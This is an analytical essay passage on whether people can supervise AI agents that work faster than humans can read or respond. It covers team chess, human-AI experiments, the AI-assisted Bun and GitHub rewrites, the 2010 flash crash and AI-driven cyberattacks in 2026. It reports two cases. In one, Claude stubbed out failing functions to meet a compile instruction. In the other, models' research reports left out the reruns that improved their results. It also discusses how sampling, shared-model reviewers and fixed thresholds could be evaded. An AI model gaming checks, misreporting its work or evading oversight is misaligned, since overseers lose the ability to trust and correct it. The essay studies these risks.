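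Zheng and Meister also collected some higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits a second is a rough typical figure, not a strict limit. An agent that wrote 100 words a second would produce 500 bits a second by the typing formula, at least ten times any of these rates.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and supervising an AI is a conscious task.

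Another criticism, made in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), is that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so they may not show what people could do with better equipment. Zheng and Meister doubt that a brain implant would help much. They predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes implants, would communicate through one at about ten bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around this limit.

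Someone can control a great deal with ten bits a second if they use them well. Choosing between two company plans takes only one bit, and a chief executive can direct thousands of people with a few such choices a day. But the executive also has to find out which plan is better, which usually means reading about both.

### How much a supervisor can read

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words. An agent that writes 100 words a second for 24 hours produces 8.64 million, which would take 72 such people to read. The leading models write somewhat more slowly at standard speed, but the fastest services write several times faster.

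A supervisor may not need to read everything, as a manager doesn't read every email staff send. The agent could condense a day's work into a 5,000-word report that takes 20 minutes to read, but it would then decide what to leave out. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, the models' final reports hardly mentioned the reruns that had made their results look better.

Reading a random sample avoids that problem and is a good way to discover an agent's bad habits, but it usually misses rare events such as a single act of sabotage. If an agent makes 100 separate harmful changes in a day, a supervisor who checks 1.4 percent of its work has about a 75 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it makes only one such change, the chance is 1.4 percent.

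### Teams of people and chess programs

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of a person and a computer compete in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he wondered how much work had gone into helping a person use the programs' power "to get something even better". He thought improving people's abilities with machines was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch.

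In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were especially good at running several programs, comparing their suggestions and choosing which positions to examine further. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

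This is a good example of Grace's point, because people with tools did better than the best machines of the time playing alone. But chess programs are now so much stronger that it is doubtful whether a human partner still adds anything. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all top-level games end in draws, but two strong programs playing alone would also draw most of their games, so the draws don't show whether the humans help. A patient person might still point a program towards a line of play it had neglected, but wouldn't have time to do so in a game with one minute for each side.

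Overruling a program improves the result only if a person is right more often than the program when they disagree. As programs get stronger, the cases where the person is right become rarer and harder to recognise.

### Experiments with human and AI teams

In many other kinds of work, people using AI have also done better than people alone but worse than AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons on tasks such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews.

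Vaccaro and her colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
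| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation tasks and decision tasks is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

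In one set of experiments, people improved on the AI's results only when they were better than the AI to begin with. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. When they identified birds, they were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think the people who knew more about birds also knew better when to ignore the AI.

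These results are a bad sign for people working with an AI that is better than they are at the task. However, most of the experiments had people take advice from older systems rather than supervise agents that work for days. They also measured how well teams did, not whether they could keep up with a fast opponent.

The participants may have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were correct.

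When the AI explained its advice and people also received this feedback, teams did 0.3 standard deviations better than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. Berger and colleagues warn that none of the studies varied feedback to test its effect, so some other difference between the studies might explain the results. They also found, in three studies with records of individual trials, that people given useful information learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were. If people learn this from experience, practice may improve results by teaching them when to let the AI decide.

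### Two programs rewritten in 2026

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days from Zig to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. He thinks the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year.

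Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Two copies reviewed each piece of code that another had written, seeing only the changes and assuming these were wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and, when he found a problem, changed their instructions rather than correcting the code himself. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked from midnight until 11:30 one morning while the team got some sleep.

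Sumner had to step in several times. Two minutes into the first full run, the copies of Claude began to undo one another's work. Later, when he told Claude to get all the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the wording of the instruction but not its purpose. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

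The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or roughly 500 million words if code is like English. Sumner would have needed more than 4,000 eight-hour days to read that much. Instead, he relied on Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions of Bun. The Rust version passed them all, though users and developers later found 19 new faults.

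The port depended on the number of copies as well as their speed. The 690 million tokens written over 11 days average about 726 a second. If all 64 copies had run the whole time, each would have written only about 11 tokens a second, far below the model's normal speed. They must have spent much of their time reading, waiting for slow disks and running tests. The code passed its tests in 11 days but took longer to reach users. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, began using the new Bun 34 days later. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release.

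For a rough comparison, suppose an engineer had used the same model through a non-agent tool, giving it one file at a time and spending ten minutes on each. The 1,448 files would have taken about six weeks. At one point the new code also had about 16,000 compiler errors, and a minute on each would have taken nearly seven more weeks. That much work would have taken about 13 weeks in total. As Grace expected, the tool would have closed most of the gap between an engineer working without AI and the agents, but the engineer would still have finished much later than the agents, even though this was a big, important job.

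GitHub, which hosts software projects, also used AI to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub divided it into 128 pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for approval, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub writes in the company's account of the project, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens.

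| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New code | about 1 million lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Lines a minute for one person to read it all in eight-hour days | about 190 | about 23 |
| Checks before approval | Tests, AI reviewers, an engineer reading part of the code | Tests and human review |
| Reported cost of AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |

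A few engineers could have read GitHub's new code as it arrived, though they might still have missed mistakes. Bun's new code arrived too fast for any small team to read all of it. The reading rates assume a five-day week for GitHub and daily reading for Bun.

In both projects, people supervised AI agents that chose their own actions over many steps. GitHub's project was closer to a person using a tool, since people had 128 chances to reject or redirect the work. Sumner mostly controlled the process and the final decision to accept the code. He could work this way because he knew the program extremely well and had very good tests. Gergely says that repeating Sumner's success requires both, along with a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

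### Why people hand over more of the work

Agents appeal to businesses because a person can give an agent an objective and leave the planning to it. Grace points out that a non-agent system might do almost the same intellectual work but would still need a person to decide what to ask it next. As the system gets faster, those decisions take up a larger share of the total time.

Suppose an agent does a job in one hour and a person takes four hours to check it. A company that checks the work takes five times as long as one that doesn't. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes six minutes, and the company that checks the work takes 41 times as long. The check still takes four hours, but it now puts the company at a much greater disadvantage against a competitor that skips it.

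Vinge expected this kind of competition to defeat attempts to hold back automation. He thought the economic and military advantages were so great that if one group banned an advance, another would get it first. He also expected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous version.

Companies still have reasons to keep the check. If it costs $400 and prevents a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, it saves $600 on average. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may feel the same about AI. But if other people would bear most of the loss, the company has less reason to pay for the check. Grace therefore expects companies to give AI systems more freedom than would be best for society.

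Competitors can avoid some of this pressure by accepting the same speed limit. Zheng and Meister mention that organisers of StarCraft tournaments let AI play against people only if it acts no faster than people can. This works because the organisers can exclude anyone who breaks the rule. Such a limit would be harder to enforce among companies in different countries, or against a criminal.

A person can also lose control while still approving every request the agent makes. Someone who approves 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, enough to read 120 words. That may be enough if the requests are short and familiar, such as refunds of a few dollars. If each one covers several pages of unfamiliar code, the person will have to trust the agent's description, and their approval will add little more than a delay.

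### Whose advantage it is

Neither rewrite meets the test of aims, because the AI's speed served the people who used it. Sumner and GitHub got the programs they wanted, and a rival could have paid for similar help. Claude's empty stand-ins weren't what Sumner wanted, but they look more like the result of following an instruction too literally than of pursuing another goal.

An agent that reliably served its owner would count as a tool for this test, however many decisions it made alone, but that reliability is hard to verify. A program can pass every test someone thought to write and still contain a hidden way in for an attacker. Bun's AI reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code. They caught many ordinary mistakes, but if the model had an aim of its own, its copies might share it and let harmful code through. A reviewer from another company would be a better safeguard against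 that, though it could have its own faults.

People using supervised AI could therefore keep close to a hostile agent on work that good tests can check quickly, and they might use AI for defence in the same way. On work that someone has to read and judge, they would fall further behind as the agent got faster, because it would not have to wait for approval. They could keep up by letting their own agents act without approval, but they would then depend on those agents to share their aims.

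## What happens when events move faster than people can respond

People could lose control of events that move too fast for them, even if every AI served its owner and none was smarter than a person. Grace and two colleagues make this argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page that compares people to the driver of a car. The car keeps moving at full speed until the driver reacts and brakes. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before braking, so even perfect brakes can't stop the car before it reaches a child who runs into the road 30 metres ahead.

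The argument has four steps. AI may make technology and society change very quickly. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. Events could then move so fast that human choices hardly affect them. Finally, a future that people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad for them. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, compare this to the game Tetris, in which the blocks fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the player loses.

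In Aguirre's example, the fern loses control of a single AGI that reports to it. In this argument, the speed can come from many systems that nobody manages as a whole, and none of them has to be an AGI.

Grace and her colleagues consider several kinds of speed. AI systems might act faster than the people they replace, or new systems might arrive faster than earlier technologies did. AI might also speed up social change or the invention of other things, such as weapons. An operator may have seconds to deal with a system that acts too fast, while a legislature may need years to deal with a new technology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the only writer Grace and Young list as discussing the argument favourably, was worried about new systems arriving too quickly. If highly capable agents appear soon after the first serious warning, researchers and governments will have little time to act on it.

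The last step is the weakest. Grace and her colleagues object that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether a civilisation survives. Nobody directed the Industrial Revolution, for example, and humanity survived it. But people made many smaller corrections along the way, such as building sewers and passing factory laws, and each of those took time.

They also object that the argument would justify worrying about a wide range of technologies, many of them harmless. To tell which ones deserve concern, we need to compare the speed at which harm grows with the speed at which people respond.

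### Growth before anyone responds

If harm doubles every *d* hours and people need *r* hours to respond, then before they do anything it grows by a factor of

2^(*r*/*d*)

Suppose a company needs three days to notice, diagnose and stop a fault that spreads between its computers. If the number of affected computers doubles every 30 days, it grows by only 7 percent in that time. If it doubles every six hours, it doubles 12 times in three days, and one affected computer becomes 4,096.

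| Harm doubles every | Growth during a three-day response | During a one-day response | During a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.07 times | 1.02 | 1.001 |
| 7 days | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.004 |
| 1 day | 8 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 6 hours | 4,096 | 16 | 1.12 |

Real harm doesn't double forever, because it runs out of targets. Many harms grow at a steady rate instead of doubling. A thief who takes $1,000 an hour has $72,000 after three days, and a thief who works twice as fast has twice as much. Speed is most dangerous when each victim helps produce the next, as in an epidemic or a bank run.

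The most important counterargument is that AI can also make people respond faster. Grace and Young point out that the pace at which people can take part in events isn't fixed. The formula supports this point, since growth depends only on the ratio of *r* to *d*. If AI makes both the spread of harm and the response ten times faster, growth stays the same.

However, the whole response has to speed up. Suppose the company takes 60 of its 72 hours to find and analyse the fault, and 12 to get managers to approve a shutdown. AI that does the analysis 100 times faster cuts the total to 12.6 hours, which makes the response almost six times faster. But if the doubling time has meanwhile fallen from 30 days to six hours, the harm grows to 4.3 times its original size before anyone stops it, compared with 1.07 times before.

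An automatic safeguard can respond without a person. A fuse cuts the current before anyone smells smoke, and some cars now brake by themselves. But someone has to choose in advance what triggers the safeguard, and it can't account for anything else. A fuse blows at the same current whether the circuit feeds a kettle or a ventilator. People also still have to decide when it is safe to switch the power back on.

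### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets already move too fast for people to respond, even without AGI. Much of the trading in American shares comes from programs that follow narrow rules and react within milliseconds.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt when an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have managed the sale personally but left it to a program, which sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

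The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describes how fast trading firms first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts it was selling.

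| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:45 pm | The E-mini falls by more than 5 percent |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 pm | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is about 9 percent down on the day |
| About 3:00 pm | Most shares are back at normal prices |

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* puts the Dow's fall at nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. The index finished the day about 3 percent down. Some individual shares moved much further, with more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their level moments before. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

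The five-second pause was automatic and too short for people to discuss. Even so, it gave buyers' programs time to return, and the E-mini began to recover as soon as trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes because the firms that normally bought them had switched off their systems.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the company's order was legitimate and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is uncertain. The fall took minutes, while regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and prosecutors took nearly five years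 to charge Sarao.

### Price events too brief to notice

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues looked for much shorter events in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, and described them in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) and a journal article the next year. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, and by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They counted sudden rises in the same way and found 18,520 events in all, about 14 every trading day.

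Johnson's team found that crashes lasting less than about 650 milliseconds were far more common than longer ones, as were price rises lasting less than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in danger. The team concluded that at this speed the market changes from one where people and machines both trade to one where only machines do.

A contest between machines is a plausible explanation, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If few people are offering to buy a share, one large sell order can make its price collapse without any such contest. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, was the main factor in these events. Most investors never noticed any of them, so an event isn't dangerous just because it is too fast for people.

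### Trading halts

On the day of the flash crash, American exchanges' rules for halting the whole market required a fall of at least 10 percent. Within about five weeks the SEC had approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 percent in five minutes. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing this pause with price bands, which for most of the day keep a large company's shares from trading more than 5 percent away from their recent average. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes. The regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to 7 percent.

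Rules that pause trading slow the machines down until people can catch up, which helps only if people can use the time. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falling prices triggered four halts across the whole US stock market. Each halt gave traders 15 minutes to think, but it didn't change the bad news that was driving prices down.

A rule for halting trading that makes sense for one share can also add to the confusion when it applies to hundreds at once. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while trading in those shares kept stopping.

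Regulators later let one exchange delay orders by a fraction of a millisecond. In *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017), Johnson warned that nobody yet understood how such a delay would affect the rest of the network.

Exchanges can enforce a halt because all the trading goes through them, and they can recognise an emergency because they see every price. Few other activities have a body that can do both. For example, a company that suspects an AI agent of misbehaving can't halt all internet activity while it investigates.

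### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers were combining software built for testing defences with cheap, openly available AI models. The agency said these systems work faster than people working without them, search more thoroughly, learn from failures instantly and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

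The weaknesses they exploited were not new, though, and the systems did not let a typical attacker do anything that would otherwise have been impossible for them. The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, because a program that tries every possible way in generates a lot of suspicious activity, but the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

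Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that someone attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent succeeded within 90 minutes. A security team that checks its alerts every morning would have been too late, even if the alerts were clear.

Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms surveyed saw dramatic increases in attacks in October, many of between 30 and 100 percent. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. But two firms had no more incidents than a year earlier, and a third, Rapid7, had 41 percent more incidents but no rise in severe ones. Security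 firms profit from alarm about attacks, so the less alarming reports are more believable.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that hackers exposed some 260 million personal records in about half a year, more than twice the country's population, and that AI powered many of the attacks. The regulator's figures count reports, which organisations may file some time after a breach.

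The agency's view that nothing was novel may not last. On 1 December it told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers hadn't planted a flaw for the models to find. The agency advised organisations to connect less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. A test site isn't a real company with staff watching it. The attacks the agency described in November also used cheaper models. If models like the two tested become as cheap as those, good practice might prevent a smaller share of attacks.

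### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI also helps software maintainers find flaws before attackers do. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

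Finding software flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. Maintainers have to confirm each report, write a repair, and check that it doesn't break anything else. Customers then have to install it, and until they do, the published repair may help an attacker see what was wrong.

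VulnCheck also found that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by the middle of November, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, the same share as in 2025, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Defenders also have to deal with many of the other 98.6 percent, because they can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

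The backlog might be temporary. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and each is gone once everyone has installed the repair. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears away the dry brush. The backlog is more likely to clear for software that somebody still maintains. But developers keep writing new code, now with AI, and some of it will contain new flaws.

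### Defending with AI

Defenders can also use AI agents. The British government is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents would find and repair weaknesses in government networks. According to Futurescot, "red" agents would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents would detect and contain attacks at machine speed.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, nevertheless thinks that defence will be harder to automate than attack, for reasons set out in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker's program can detect at once whether it has broken in, while a defender's program may have no clear sign that it has succeeded. An attacker also loses little if an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it, which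 brings back the human delay that automation was supposed to remove.

The number of false alarms makes this worse. If a defensive program checks a million actions a day, one of which is an attack, and wrongly blocks only one in 10,000 legitimate actions, it will block about 100 legitimate actions a day. Few people will mind if these blocks only delay emails, but a hospital may turn the program off if one of them stops its drug orders.

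The NCSC suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, importance, predictability and reversibility. An organisation could safely let a program disconnect one laptop for ten minutes, since someone can reconnect it, but not delete the laptop's files. Similarly, exchanges can let software pause trading for five minutes without human approval because a mistaken pause does limited damage.

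Acting fast can do damage even when people make the decisions. In October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in a common programming language. Meanwhile, American officials were investigating outages that seemed to come partly from organisations rushing to install fixes.

### When more of the same becomes a different problem

The autumn attacks were mostly familiar ones, only faster and more numerous. That can still change the problem, because the people who respond can handle only so many cases. If cases arrive and finish at random, the average time from a victim's call to the end of the case is

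1 / (cases the team can finish per week − cases that arrive per week)

A team that can finish ten cases a week and receives five will finish each one, on average, 1.4 days after it arrives. If the team receives 9.5 a week, the average rises to two weeks. Attacks have risen by 90 percent, well within the range that the security firms reported, but victims wait ten times as long. If the harm to each victim doubles every week, it grows by 15 percent in 1.4 days and quadruples in two weeks. If ten or more cases arrive each week, the queue keeps growing until the team turns people away, as Sygnia did.

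In this way, an increase in the speed or number of attacks can defeat a safeguard without any new kind of attack. The attackers used old methods, but that made little difference to the victims Sygnia rejected. Institutions can recover, though. In the same calculation, if the team hires enough people to finish 15 cases a week, each case takes about 1.3 days again. Training investigators takes months, so the team needs either the number of attacks to level off long enough to train them or AI to do more of the investigating.

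The flash crash clearly meets the test of response, because nobody could have stepped in during the worst few seconds. It meets neither of the other tests, because the programs had no aims of their own and produced only a price that people soon corrected. The cyberattacks meet the test of response at some organisations, such as one that checks its alerts once a day, but not at those that have followed the NCSC's advice. People can be too slow to respond even when no AGI is involved, and a system that meets only this test may be quite manageable.

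Institutions did adapt to fast trading, but the price bands came 35 months after the crash. The trading programs of 2010 weren't trying to defeat the new rules during that time. An AGI with an *s* of 100 could do about 290 years of thinking in 35 months. If it had a reason to get around a fixed threshold, it could look for a way to do harm while staying just below it. Regulators could keep changing the threshold, but they would need to know that something had gone wrong.

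### Losses that people can't reverse

The exchanges could cancel bad trades the same day. A company can restore its files from a backup, if it has one, and a bank can return stolen money. But nobody can retrieve the personal records that hackers took in Japan. People can change their passwords, but not their dates of birth or medical histories.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control over AI by severity and duration. A damaging failure that people can contain ranks below one they can't end. Speed affects both kinds, but people get another chance to respond after a failure they can contain. Regulators, for example, wrote the trading halts after seeing what had gone wrong, and rewrote them when the first version proved too simple.

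When an event could cause a permanent loss, the number of events matters as well as their speed. None of the 18,520 price events that Johnson's team counted did lasting damage to the market as a whole. If each had carried a one in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying the market, the chance of that happening within the five years would have been 84 percent. With only one such event a year, the chance would have been 0.05 percent, and regulators would probably have had time to learn from the harmless ones.

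To prevent irreversible harm, people therefore have to decide beforehand what a system can access and which of its actions require permission. A laboratory that makes dangerous materials can require two people to approve every order, and the AI that places the orders then has to wait for them, however fast it thinks. This causes little delay when orders are rare, but the owners of a business that places thousands of orders an hour would be under pressure to let the AI approve them itself.
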